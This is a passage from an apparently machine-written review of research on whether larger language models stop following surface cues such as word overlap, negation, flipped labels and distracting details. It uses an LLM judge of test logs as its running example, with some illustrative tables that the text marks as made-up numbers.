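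*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested the eleven winning tasks on larger models, up to Google's PaLM with 540 billion parameters. On six of the tasks, performance fell with size and then rose again, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. Adding a single solved example to the prompt made all the tasks that had got worse with size either U-shaped or flat. When the prompt also led the model through intermediate reasoning steps, performance on many of the U-shaped tasks improved steadily with size.

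The six reversals make it risky to assume that a downward trend will continue in larger models. They also make "larger models read past familiar wording" too simple, because a mid-sized model could do worse than both a smaller and a larger one. Replacing a small judge with a mid-sized one might therefore increase false accepts.

The contest paid people to find tasks with inverse scaling, so we can't use the winning tasks to estimate how common it is. The larger models had more training as well as more parameters, so the upward turn may not come from size alone.

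### Labels against habit

Another cue is the usual meaning of a label. Suppose a prompt contains a dozen film reviews, with every glowing review labeled "negative" and every damning one labeled "positive", and the model has to label one more glowing review. It would answer "negative" if it followed the examples, but "positive" if it followed the usual meaning of the labels.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested several model families with such flipped labels, including PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The small models mostly ignored the examples and kept to the labels' ordinary meaning, while the large ones followed the examples, so their accuracy on the original labels dropped well below chance.

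The results with flipped labels are some of the better evidence that size itself matters, because the PaLM models come from one family and had almost the same amount of training text. But the OpenAI models that were also tested differed in their later training, which affected the results. Training a model to follow instructions made it better at learning labels with no natural meaning, such as "foo" and "bar", but more inclined to keep to the ordinary meaning of labels when they were flipped. A large model with instruction training can therefore behave more like a small one when labels are flipped.

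Users also may not want a judge to follow flipped labels. If a developer accidentally mislabels a few solved examples in the prompt, a judge that sticks to the labels' ordinary meaning will do better. The experiment tests whether the prompt can override an association from training. A judge that reads "no tests collected" beside "exit 0" needs that ability, but it also has to recognise which part of the prompt should take priority.

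### Form without meaning

"I couldn't lift the blue crate, let alone the red crate" implies that the red crate is heavier. Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) asked in *Unpacking Let Alone* whether small models learn this meaning along with the grammar of "let alone". They trained models with 97 million parameters on about 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person encounters in childhood. The training text contained "let alone" fewer than 300 times.

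The grammar test used changes that spoil a sentence with "let alone" but not one with "and". For example, "I could lift the blue crate let alone the red crate" is wrong because "let alone" normally needs a negation, while "I could lift the blue crate and the red crate" is fine. A model got an item right if the change lowered the probability of the "let alone" sentence more than that of the "and" sentence, both with the original colour order and with the colours swapped. The probabilities were adjusted for sentence length and word frequency. Guessing would score 25%, and the models scored between 88% and 99% on three such rules.

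For the meaning, each sentence about the crates had two possible continuations:

- The red crate is heavier than the blue crate.
- The blue crate is heavier than the red crate.

Only the first continuation makes sense after "let alone", while either could be true after "and". The models should therefore favour the first continuation more strongly after "let alone" than after "and". They did so for both colour orders in only 4.9% of items, below the 25% expected from guessing.

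A score that low is more likely to come from a small, consistent preference than from the models having learned the meaning backwards. With such a preference, a model's answers for the two colour orders are not independent guesses. In this example, the wrong continuation names the colours in the same order as the original sentence. If "let alone" makes a model slightly more inclined than "and" does to repeat that order, it will fail both versions. Scivetti and colleagues found that the differences in probability were close to zero, which fits a weak preference better than a firmly learned but wrong meaning.

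The models did not need examples of "let alone" to score well on grammar. Models trained on text without the phrase or its close relatives, such as "much less", still scored between 92% and 98% on the three rules. Their score for meaning rose to 9.3%, still well below chance. Models can evidently learn the grammar of a rare phrase from the words around it and from similar sentences, without learning what the phrase implies.

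GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 94% on a version of the meaning test, but that figure is not comparable with the small models' 4.9%. GPT-4.1 was instructed to understand "let alone" and asked to choose, by letter, which of two sentences was more likely to be true. The small models were instead scored on the probabilities they gave to sentences, which had to shift more after "let alone" than after "and". Guessing would get half of the individual A-or-B questions right, and Scivetti and colleagues do not specify whether GPT-4.1 also had to succeed with both colour orders.

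The models also differ in almost every other way. GPT-4.1 had far more training text and was trained to follow instructions, and OpenAI has not published its size. The comparison shows that a language model can solve the items, but not whether the small models needed more parameters, more text or a question they could understand. A better test would be to train models of several sizes on the same 100 million words, then train one size on increasing amounts of text.

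### Separating size from training

Most of these comparisons change the training along with the size, and a broader survey suggests that this matters. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters on grammar, word meaning and sentence meaning. Size (on a logarithmic scale) explained about half of the variation in these scores, compared with about 80% for remembered facts.

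The remaining variation in language scores was large enough for a small model to outscore a much larger one. Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.62, while Gemma 2 with 9 billion scored 0.61. Within the Qwen2.5 family, scores mostly rose with size and reached 0.77 at 32 billion. But the tests in this survey don't separate following surface cues from understanding meaning. They include MNLI, on which BERT-base scored 84% while failing HANS.

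Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, give another example of a change of model family that can look like an effect of size. They trained models further on text with scrambled word order and measured how much worse the models predicted it than ordinary text. With one scrambling rule, the penalty was 30% for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with over 100 million parameters, and 17% for Llama 3.2 with a billion. Within Qwen2.5, going from half a billion to 14 billion parameters lowered it only from 13% to 10%. The larger drop, from GPT-2 to Llama, came with a change of family, training data and year. It is also unclear whether a lower penalty means better reading. The model might handle unusual word order well, or it might rely less on word order, which would make it worse at sentences about who paid whom.

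The following table lists the smallest model that read past each cue, meaning that it got at least two thirds of the misleading items right. It leaves out models trained on items built like those in the test. The threshold is arbitrary, and a smaller model with better training might also have passed.

| Surface cue | Smallest model that reads past it | Test | Year | What else could explain the result |
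|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, when deciding whether one sentence entails another | RoBERTa-base, 125 million parameters (77%) | HANS | 2022 | More training text than BERT, and six passes of fine-tuning |
| Word overlap, when deciding whether two questions mean the same | None up to 355 million (best score 42%) | PAWS | 2022 | The task's training data may contain few exceptions |
| Word overlap, when deciding whether a passage answers a question | RoBERTa-base, 125 million (67%) | ALSQA | 2022 | Training to mark the answer in the passage, which also raised ELECTRA's scores |
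| A known fact, when the sentence contains "not" | None up to 340 million | Negated LAMA | 2019 | Training by filling in missing words |
| A misleading word before the question | None (only BERT-large, 340 million, tested) | Misprimed LAMA | 2019 | No comparison of sizes |
| Familiar wording and patterns | No common size; six of eleven contest tasks, not all about wording, turned upward | Inverse Scaling Prize tasks | 2022 | More training as well as more parameters |
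| The usual meaning of a label | Only the larger models, with no exact threshold | Flipped labels | 2023 | Instruction training, which strengthens the habit |
| Sentence form, when the meaning of "let alone" decides | GPT-4.1, size unpublished (94%) | "Let alone" continuations | 2025 | Far more text, instruction training and a different kind of test |

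## Which surface cues still mislead large models?

Some surface cues mislead large language models as much as small ones, and a few may mislead them more. The best-known experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models that developers have since replaced, so the scores don't describe current models. They still show that a larger model can lose its whole advantage over a smaller one when a cue suggests the wrong answer.

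### Cues planted in the prompt

A model can pick up a shortcut from the prompt, without further training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four solved examples of a simple task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They added a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." to the examples with one of the two labels. They then added the same text to the end of test items whose right answer was the other label, so that a model relying on it would get them wrong.

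They concluded that larger models rely more on such shortcuts. Averaging their results for OPT, a family of models from Meta, over four datasets and both additions gives a more complicated picture:

| Parameters | Accuracy on ordinary items | Accuracy when the cue misleads |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 84% | 65% |
| 2.7 billion | 83% | 65% |
| 6.7 billion | 87% | 67% |
| 13 billion | 90% | 64% |

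The drop is just under 20 points for the three smaller models and 26 points for the largest, so the trend depends mostly on one model. The largest model scores higher than the others on ordinary items, but the misleading cue removes that lead and leaves it slightly behind them, by about three points at most.

The size of a drop in accuracy also depends on how accurate the model was without the cue. The added word lowered accuracy by an average of 34 points for the larger of two GPT-2 models and only 1 point for the smaller one, but the smaller one was close to guessing without the cue.

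Tang and colleagues report the same trend for a second kind of task, copying a director's name or a departure date out of a sentence. But their OPT results show the opposite, since the 13-billion-parameter model lost less than the 1.3-billion-parameter model in all four comparisons.

The flipped-label experiments suggest why a larger model might be more exposed to cues in a prompt. The large PaLM models were better at learning an unusual rule from a few examples, and the same ability lets a model learn an accidental rule, such as "reviews that end with this sentence are positive", when it fits the examples as well as the intended rule does. When Tang and colleagues used eight examples, planting the cue in one of them did more damage than planting it in four. The cue could also be a writing style, such as Shakespearean or biblical. A developer who shows a judge a few accepted logs could create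 a similar cue by accident, for instance if all of them come from the same project.

### Six cues and four kinds of prompt

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested cues in the text the model has to judge. The task was again to decide whether one sentence entails another. Three of their six cues came from HANS. For the other three, they changed ordinary sentence pairs in ways meant to keep the answer the same. They added a truism containing a negation, such as "and green is not red", repeated a phrase like "red is red" five times, or rewrote the first sentence in biblical English.

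The models included three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, a 2023 family from Meta. This table gives their accuracy on the HANS items where word overlap misleads, with balanced accuracy in brackets:

| Prompt | 7 billion | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 40% (58%) | 42% (71%) | 41% (54%) |
| Three solved examples | 75% (71%) | 49% (73%) | 4% (52%) |
| Question, with step-by-step reasoning | 46% (59%) | 75% (67%) | 70% (72%) |
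| Solved examples, with step-by-step reasoning | 35% (57%) | 51% (62%) | 66% (72%) |

Given three solved examples, the largest model answered "entails" almost every time. When the prompt asked it to reason first, it got 70% of the misleading items right, so it could ignore the cue but often didn't. In both step-by-step reasoning rows, balanced accuracy rises with model size.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models use shortcuts more unless they reason step by step, and they report a similar pattern for Llama 3. Their Llama 2 results clearly support this only when the prompt includes solved examples. When the prompt contained only the question, the 70-billion-parameter model matched the 7-billion one on word overlap and beat it on the other two HANS cues. The 13-billion model did worst on those two cues, scoring 6% and 1%.

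GPT-4, the strongest model in the test, got every misleading word-overlap item from HANS right when given only the question. HANS had been public since 2019, so some of its items may have been in GPT-4's training data. Adding a truism with a negation to ordinary pairs lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86% to 54%, about the same as the 13-billion-parameter Llama model's 55%.

Flaws in the test may explain part of that fall. The first sentence doesn't mention green or red, so a careful reader might hesitate to say it entails a second sentence that does. One of the additions, "and history never change", isn't a truism. But GPT-4 also answered "contradiction" more often when the negation was added, which suggests it treated "not" as a sign of contradiction.

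In film reviews, the same kind of addition did much less harm, and the harm shrank with model size. It lowered the scores of the three Llama models by 8, 4 and 1 points, and GPT-4's by 3. Whether a larger model resists a cue therefore depends on the task as well as the cue.

### Irrelevant details in arithmetic

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi and colleagues (2023) added a sentence irrelevant to the answer to school arithmetic problems, and accuracy fell sharply. It recovered somewhat when the researchers told the model to ignore irrelevant information or took the most common answer from several attempts.

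*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2024) includes a harder version of its problems, with added details that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, someone picks kiwis on three days, and five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. A number next to a word like "smaller" often signals subtraction, but here the smaller kiwis still count toward the total. Such details lowered accuracy by up to 65%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, lost less than 20 points.

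Later reasoning models differ in how they handle irrelevant details. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) used simple counting questions with distracting information, such as how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, with an irrelevant probability about the fruits' varieties added. Anthropic's Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distraction but tended to go wrong when a question resembled a well-known problem. Step-by-step reasoning helped Llama 2 with word overlap, but the Claude result shows that more reasoning can also give an irrelevant detail more influence. In a judging task, *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found that phrases such as "wait, let me think" swayed reasoning models more than standard models of similar size.

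New training methods can also create new shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned by trial and error when to search the web and when to run Python code. During training, the researchers added a meaningless index label to factual questions, where searching helps. When they added the label to arithmetic problems, the agent searched far more often, though searching didn't help. On the paper's measure, the increase was 39.2 for GSM8K (the school math problems that the tests with irrelevant details build on) and 19.9 for a harder collection.

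In the reverse experiment, planting a cue for code in mathematical training questions hardly changed how often the agent ran Python on factual questions, with shifts between −0.3 and +3.8. The agent had improved steadily at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics, which may be why it learned to follow only the cue for searching. This suggests that successful training can itself teach an agent to rely on a shortcut.

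### Possible and impossible events

A word can be a cue simply because it belongs to the same topic as the rest of the text. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, tested whether this kind of cue can make a model prefer an impossible sentence to an unlikely one. Their English items came in sets like this one, which completes "The cure for the disease was discovered by the ...":

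| Last word | Possible | Typical | Related to the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

Medication and stamps can't discover anything because they aren't alive. A model got a pair right if it gave the possible sentence a higher probability than the impossible one, so guessing would score 50%. Each comparison used 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin. The models were base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

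The hardest comparison was between "guest", which is a possible ending, and "medication", which is impossible but fits the topic better. Every model scored below 50% in English, from 17% for Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters to 43% for BLOOM with 1.7 billion. In Mandarin, the scores ranged from 22% to 50%. The same models all scored at least 95% when the possible ending was typical and the impossible one was unrelated to the topic, as with "doctor" and "stamp".

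Michaelov and colleagues then turned to Pythia, a size ladder with models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The figures are for the fully trained models:

| Possible and impossible endings | 14 million | 410 million | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor, stamp | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| doctor, medication | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| patient, stamp | 74% | 96% | 95% |
| patient, medication | 56% | 70% | 74% |
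| guest, stamp | 56% | 74% | 74% |
| guest, medication | 30% | 28% | 29% |

Larger models clearly do better on the first five comparisons, though most of the gain appears by 410 million parameters. On "guest" and "medication", the scores of the smallest and largest models differ by a single pair. The models in between score from 25% to 38%, with no consistent trend by size.

Pythia also has saved copies from different points in training. Before any training, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 46% on the hardest comparison, close to chance. That fell to 25% after 8,000 training steps and ended at 29%. Over the same 8,000 steps, its score on "doctor" and "medication" rose from 43% to 88%. So the model was learning what typically happens while it was also learning which words belong together, and on the hardest items it followed the word association.

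In several other families, the larger models did worse on the hardest comparison:

| Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 41% (560 million) | 38% (7.1 billion) |
| XGLM | 33% (564 million) | 25% (7.5 billion) |
| mGPT | 37% (1.3 billion) | 30% (13 billion) |

These differences are about 5 to 13 pairs out of 154, which is weak evidence that size makes things worse. Qwen2 and OLMo 2 improved slightly with size. The biggest change was between two generations of Google's Gemma. The first-generation models scored 40% and 41%, and their successors of similar size scored 18% and 17%, so the changes in design or training mattered far more than parameter count.

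Word frequency also strongly affected the results, since models give common words higher probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues controlled for this statistically and still found separate effects of topic and typicality.

A more serious objection is that a base model's probabilities estimate what people write, which isn't quite the same as what is possible. Texts about cures mention medication far more often than guests. A model trained to follow instructions might well answer correctly if asked whether medication can make a discovery. The experiment therefore shows that the topic still influences predictions as models grow, but not that large models believe in impossible events. In a model used as a judge, further training may only partly counteract this influence. In a log full of words about testing, a sentence that reports a successful run fits the topic even if no tests ran.

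### Kinds of meaning that improve less

Recognizing the impossible sentences depends on knowing what is alive. A comparison with human ratings suggests that scale may help less with this than with other aspects of meaning. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) asked 20 people and five models to rate 766 Chinese words on ten dimensions, including space, time, causality, emotion and animacy (whether something is alive). They ranked the models from GPT-3.5 through DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-4.1.

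Agreement with the human ratings rose along this ranking for eight of the ten dimensions. The exceptions were emotion and animacy, which showed no statistically significant trend.

Hong and colleagues also recorded the brain activity of a storyteller and 22 listeners, and measured how well the ratings explained the activity that the storyteller and listeners shared. They then checked how much of what a model's ratings explained was also explained by the human ratings. This overlap grew along the ranking for every dimension except emotion and causality. Emotion was the only dimension that improved on neither measure, while animacy improved only in overlap.

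The ranking relies on outside estimates of the models' sizes, and Hong and colleagues treat it as a rough order of capability. The models also differ in training and release date. A model that disagrees with people about how strongly a word suggests life may still answer questions about living things correctly. The comparison supports only the conclusion that average scores can improve while scores on some kinds of meaning barely do.

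### Crude cues and subtle ones

A larger model may stop following a crude cue and start following a subtle one that a smaller model can't detect. This would explain why size can help a lot in some tests and only a little in others.

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) studies whether transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, can tell which statements are provable. It distinguishes superficial features, such as the number of tokens, which a very simple calculation can detect, from structural features, such as how a problem's parts connect, which take more computation to find. Either kind can be a surface cue. The paper balances its data so that both kinds predict the answer less well, but notes that a model may still find more complicated cues.

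In a test log, the word "passed" is a crude cue. A subtler one might be how long the run took compared with other runs of the same project. An empty run, in which no tests execute, usually finishes almost at once, so a normal running time suggests that tests ran. But slow setup can make an empty run last 3.1 seconds. A larger judge might accept that run because of its running time, a mistake that a small judge can't make if it ignores running times.

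Larger models learn both subtle cues and the intended rule more easily. If a cue is easier to learn than the rule, models in some range of sizes may have learned the cue but not yet the rule. As size increases, accuracy on misleading items would fall at the start of this range and rise again at the end, which is one possible cause of U-shaped scaling. If the cue is crude, even the smallest model tested may already be in the range, so the results would show only the improvement.

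GPT-4's scores on the Shortcut Suite fit this account, since the model no longer followed word overlap but was still misled by an irrelevant "not". They also fit the simpler explanation that larger models get better at resisting every cue, but improve faster on some than on others. The flat Pythia scores don't distinguish between the two explanations either. There is good evidence that large models keep some shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that they take up new ones.

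### How to tell an exchange from plain improvement

An experiment could distinguish between the two accounts by training models of several sizes on logs that contain a crude cue and a subtle cue, both equally reliable. The researchers would then collect test logs that every model judges correctly when neither cue is misleading, so that all the models start from the same accuracy, unlike in the OPT and GPT-2 comparisons. They would then change one cue at a time to point to the wrong answer and count how many of each model's judgements change.

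Suppose there are 200 such logs, and the results for a small and a large judge are as follows (all the numbers are made up):

| Judgements that change | Small judge | Large judge, if it simply improves | Large judge, if it exchanges cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude cue misleads | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Subtle cue misleads | 5 | 3 | 30 |

Only the last column shows one weakness replaced by another, because the large judge changes more answers there than the small one when the subtle cue misleads. If the large judge had changed five answers there, it would have kept the old weakness without gaining a new one.

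The experiment would need a control edit of the same size that has no association with either answer. If the large judge changed as many judgements after that edit, it would be sensitive to edits in general. The cues should also mislead in both directions, towards accepting hollow passes and towards rejecting sound runs, so that a judge that has only become stricter isn't mistaken for one that has stopped following a cue. Finally, the experiment would need judges of several sizes, because a very large judge might have learned to rely on the deciding phrase and so not show a shortcut that misleads smaller ones.

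## What changes inside a model as it grows?

Test scores show that some larger models stop following some surface cues, but not how they do it. A larger model might use more of the text around a word, combine skills that a smaller one can't combine, have room for rarer skills, or organise what it has learned differently. The main experiments on these ideas used next-word prediction, simple questions and artificial puzzles rather than judging test logs, so applying their results to that task is an inference.

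### From short runs of words to longer ones

An n-gram is a run of *n* words. "No tests collected" is a 3-gram and contains two 2-grams, "no tests" and "tests collected". Older language models were tables of n-gram counts. To predict the word after "all the tests", a 2-gram model looks up which words most often followed "tests" in its training text, while a 3-gram model looks up which words most often followed "the tests". A 1-gram model ignores the context and gives common words a high probability.

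A model that knew only short n-grams would predict words about success after any log that ended in "exit 0".

Early in training, neural networks' predictions look as if they came from such tables, although the networks don't store them. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 copies of models, including the Pythia models, saved at different stages of training. Each copy predicted words in sentences that were not in its training text. At first the predictions matched word frequency. With more training, they came to match 2-grams, then 3-grams and so on up to 5-grams, the longest tested, while the match with shorter n-grams weakened. This order was the same for every model size and for three network designs.

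By the end of training, the smaller models' predictions matched 5-grams about as well as the larger models' did, but they stayed closer to word frequency. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may depend on short n-grams because their capacity is limited. However, they measured only correlations, and even a model that understood every sentence would often agree with n-gram counts, because people often use common phrases.

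Word frequency, 5-grams and a word's similarity to its context together explained 86% to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions at the early peak. This share later fell most for the largest models, which suggests they had learned something more complex, but it stayed above 50% even for them.

The shift to longer n-grams can't by itself explain how a judge reads the payments log. Six words ("Finished in 3.1 s" and "exit 0") separate the deciding phrase, "no tests collected", from the judge's answer, so even a perfect 5-gram model couldn't connect the two. The shift may be a sign that larger models use more context in general, but the judge needs to use the right part of it.

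### More parameters or more training?

The evidence that models learn simple patterns first comes mostly from studying models during training. In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) generated nonsense text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single tokens or of pairs of tokens. Pythia models got better at predicting this text for the first 64 to 256 training steps, then got worse until about step 1,000. Their error reached its first low point earlier on the single-token text than on the token-pair text. *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) also found that language models learn relations among a few tokens before relations among many.

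Belrose and colleagues tested the idea more directly with pictures, where they could make a simple cue conflict with the rest of the image. They edited pictures from one category, such as aeroplanes, so that their average pixel values and the correlations between pixels matched those of another category, such as birds. There were ten categories, so a network guessing at random would pick the second category 10% of the time, and one that recognised the original object would pick it less often. Partway through training, one type of network picked it more than 40% of the time. By the end of training, the networks were much less sensitive to such edits.

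The learning curves were nearly the same for networks of different sizes, so in this experiment longer training moved the networks past a simple cue, and extra parameters made little difference. The networks had at most about 50 million parameters and classified small pictures, so much larger language models may behave differently.

Model size did matter late in the language experiment. The models improved again at predicting the nonsense text, probably because they had learned to pick up its statistics as they read it. Small Pythia models then got worse again, but large ones didn't. Belrose and colleagues speculate that a large model has enough capacity to keep the short-range patterns it learned early, while a small one partly loses them as it learns others. If so, a large model may rely less than a small one on short n-grams in ordinary sentences, yet retain them better.

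It is also unclear whether simplicity is the reason models learn simple patterns first. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, suggests that models may instead learn frequent patterns first, and that simple patterns happen to be frequent in the data. The two explanations lead to different predictions for a test-log phrase like "no tests collected", which is only three words long but rare in most text. Even a small model should learn the phrase early if complexity is the obstacle, but late if the obstacle is rarity.

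### Two skills that must combine

A model can also fail because it has only one of the two skills it needs. *Beyond Positive Scaling* (Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to explain why larger models sometimes do worse on negated questions. Its questions, a winning entry in the Inverse Scaling Prize, include "Lizards do not have a?", with the options "tail" and "song". The right answer is "song", but a model that ignores "not" would answer "tail".

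Let *r* be the probability that a model would answer the plain question correctly, and *q* the probability that it applies the negation by switching to the other option. There are two ways to get the negated question right. The model can find the plain answer and switch, with probability *rq*, or it can get the plain answer wrong and fail to switch, with probability (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*). If the two skills are independent, then

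accuracy = *rq* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose a small model has *r* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1. Its accuracy is 0.06 + 0.36 = 0.42. A medium-sized model is better at plain questions but no better at negation, so *r* is 0.9, *q* is still 0.1, and accuracy is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If a large model also learns to apply the negation, so that *r* and *q* are both 0.9, its accuracy is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Accuracy falls and then rises, although neither skill gets worse.

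The formula can also take this form:

accuracy = ½ + 2(*r* − ½)(*q* − ½)

When *q* is below one half, a higher *r* lowers the accuracy, as it did for the medium-sized model.

The same reasoning applies to the test log that read "0 passed (no tests collected)". Here *r* is the probability that a judge takes a line such as "42 passed" as a sign of success, and *q* is the probability that it takes account of the zero. The next table uses the same made-up values and assumes that the judge never sees a zero in a log that doesn't have one:

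| Judge | *r* | *q* | Sound runs accepted | Hollow passes rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.1 | 60% | 42% | 51% |
| Medium | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 18% | 54% |
| Large | 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 82% | 86% |

The small judge rejects more than twice as many hollow passes as the medium one, but its verdict barely depends on which kind of log it is given. It rejects 42% of the hollow passes and 40% of the sound runs. A developer who tested the judges only on hollow passes would wrongly conclude that the small one reads logs better.

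Real logs are harder than negated questions in that a judge has to connect each zero with the right word, rather than treat every zero as bad. Many test programs print "0 failed" after a successful run, while "0 passed" is a bad sign. Rust's summary of an empty run contains both.

### How well does the formula fit?

Zhang and colleagues measured the two skills separately, the first by asking models the plain questions and the second by testing whether models could tell a negated question from a plain one. Guessing on the second test scores 50%, so they converted its scores to *q*, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. As models grew, accuracy on plain questions rose fairly steadily, while accuracy at telling the two kinds of question apart stayed near 50% and then rose steeply.

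Comparing the formula's predictions with the reported results is informative, even though the formula wasn't intended to predict exact scores. These results are for a series of GPT-3 models with extra training, prompted without hints or solved examples. The last two models are later versions of davinci rather than the next sizes up.

| Model | Plain questions right | Negated and plain questions told apart | *q* | Accuracy from the formula | Measured accuracy |
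|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| curie | 51% | 50% | 0 | 49% | 48% |
| davinci | 88% | 51% | 0.02 | 14% | 31% |
| davinci-v2 | 94% | 95% | 0.90 | 85% | 56% |
| davinci-v3 | 95% | 99% | 0.98 | 93% | 71% |

The formula gets the fall and the rise right, but davinci-v2 scores 29 points lower than the formula predicts. With 100 questions, chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. More likely, recognising a negated question is a different skill from applying the negation when answering it. Likewise, a judge might mention "no tests collected" when summarising a log but not take it into account when deciding whether to accept the run.

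The biggest improvement in the table also came between two versions of davinci, so better training may explain much of the improvement. When the prompt included solved examples with written-out reasoning, accuracy generally rose with size instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues also chose their 100 questions from ones that larger models clearly answered better in their plain versions, which makes the fall steeper than it would be for a random selection.

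In a further experiment, they changed the training data themselves. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on film reviews followed by a sentence such as "This does suggest it is good". In a small share of cases, the sentence contained "does not suggest" instead. They then tested the models on negated sentences:

| Share of negated sentences in training | Effect of model size on accuracy |
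|---|---|
| 0.01% | Falls |
| 0.1% | Falls, then rises |
| 1% | Rises |

This is the paper's best evidence for what causes the pattern, because only the share of negated sentences changed between these runs. It shows that rarity can determine whether larger models in a family do better or worse at negation. "Not" is as simple a word at 0.01% as at 1%, so the result supports the view that frequency matters in addition to complexity. Training on the same data three times instead of once had a similar effect. At 0.01%, performance fell and then rose with model size instead of only falling, and at 0.1% it rose steadily instead of falling first.

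### Rare skills come later

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers a more general explanation of why rare skills would need larger models. Its hypothesis is that a model's knowledge consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each of which the model either has or lacks. Some skills help with prediction more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large has room for ten times as many skills.

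They also assume that the usefulness of skills follows a power law. The frequency with which a model can use the skill at rank *k* is

*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(α + 1)

where α is a positive number. As a model gains skills in this order, its average prediction error falls smoothly towards a minimum, and the part above that minimum is proportional to *n*^−α, where *n* is the number of skills learned. Each new skill is a small jump, but the average over a huge number of skills hides the jumps. Whether abilities really appear suddenly is disputed.

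Michaud and colleagues estimated α at 0.083 for the Pythia models from how prediction error fell with size. With this value, if one model is ten times as large as another, its rarest skill is about 12 times as rare, because 10^1.083 is about 12.

A judge might need one skill to associate "exit 0" with success and another to recognise that "no tests collected" overrides it. If predicting the training text required the first skill 1,000 times as often (a made-up figure), the second would be about 590 times as far down a ranking of skills by frequency, since 1,000^(1/1.083) is about 590. If a model with 10 million parameters were just large enough to learn the first skill, learning the second would take about 5.9 billion parameters. Models between those sizes would learn the first skill but not the second.

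The amount of training text also limits what a model can learn, because each skill takes a minimum number of examples. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same account to argue that a larger model gains less when it has too little distinct text, since repeating the same text adds no new rare skills. This fits poorly with the GPT-2 experiment, where going through the same data three times helped models with negation. Repetition may help a model learn from the examples it has, even if it can't replace missing ones.

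### Are skills really separate?

Michaud and colleagues tested their account on 500 artificial puzzles. Each puzzle required a network to compute whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones contained an even or an odd number of ones. The three positions differed between puzzles, and some puzzles appeared far more often than others. Larger networks solved more puzzles, roughly in order of frequency. Each puzzle usually went from unsolved to solved within a narrow range of network sizes, while the average error across puzzles declined smoothly with size. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but because the researchers designed the puzzles to be separate and their frequencies to follow a power law, it doesn't show that language works the same way.

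Real text gave weaker support for the idea that models learn discrete skills. For a few tokens, the Pythia models' predictions improved sharply at one model size, but for most they improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues can explain this if predicting most tokens takes many skills, but they admit that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

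Another problem is deciding what counts as one skill. "No tests collected" is rare, but phrases with "no" before a noun are very common. If a general skill for such phrases also covers test logs, even a fairly small model could have it. If the model has to learn separately that "passed" means nothing when no tests ran, the skill could come very late. The quanta account doesn't predict which is right. In the "let alone" results, small models learned the phrase's grammar from similar sentences but not its meaning, which suggests that the distinction is real.

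The account also treats skills as independent, although some clearly depend on others. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained their attention on 91 simple tasks, recording when models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters reached a fixed accuracy on each one during training. Some tasks combined others, such as turning "run" into "running" and then putting it in capitals. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean identical orders). Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came late.

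Liu and colleagues found that in 54 of 76 cases where a task combined others, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases models learned it before one of its parts, and in three before both. So a model would probably learn the meanings of "0" and "passed" before the meaning of "0 passed". But Liu and colleagues compared points in training rather than finished models of different sizes, so we can't tell from their results which skills a small model will never learn.

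*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quanta account predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how quickly models improve with more training steps. It proposes an alternative in which learning one skill sets off the next. For a rare phrase, the delay would then depend partly on which other skills the model has to learn first.

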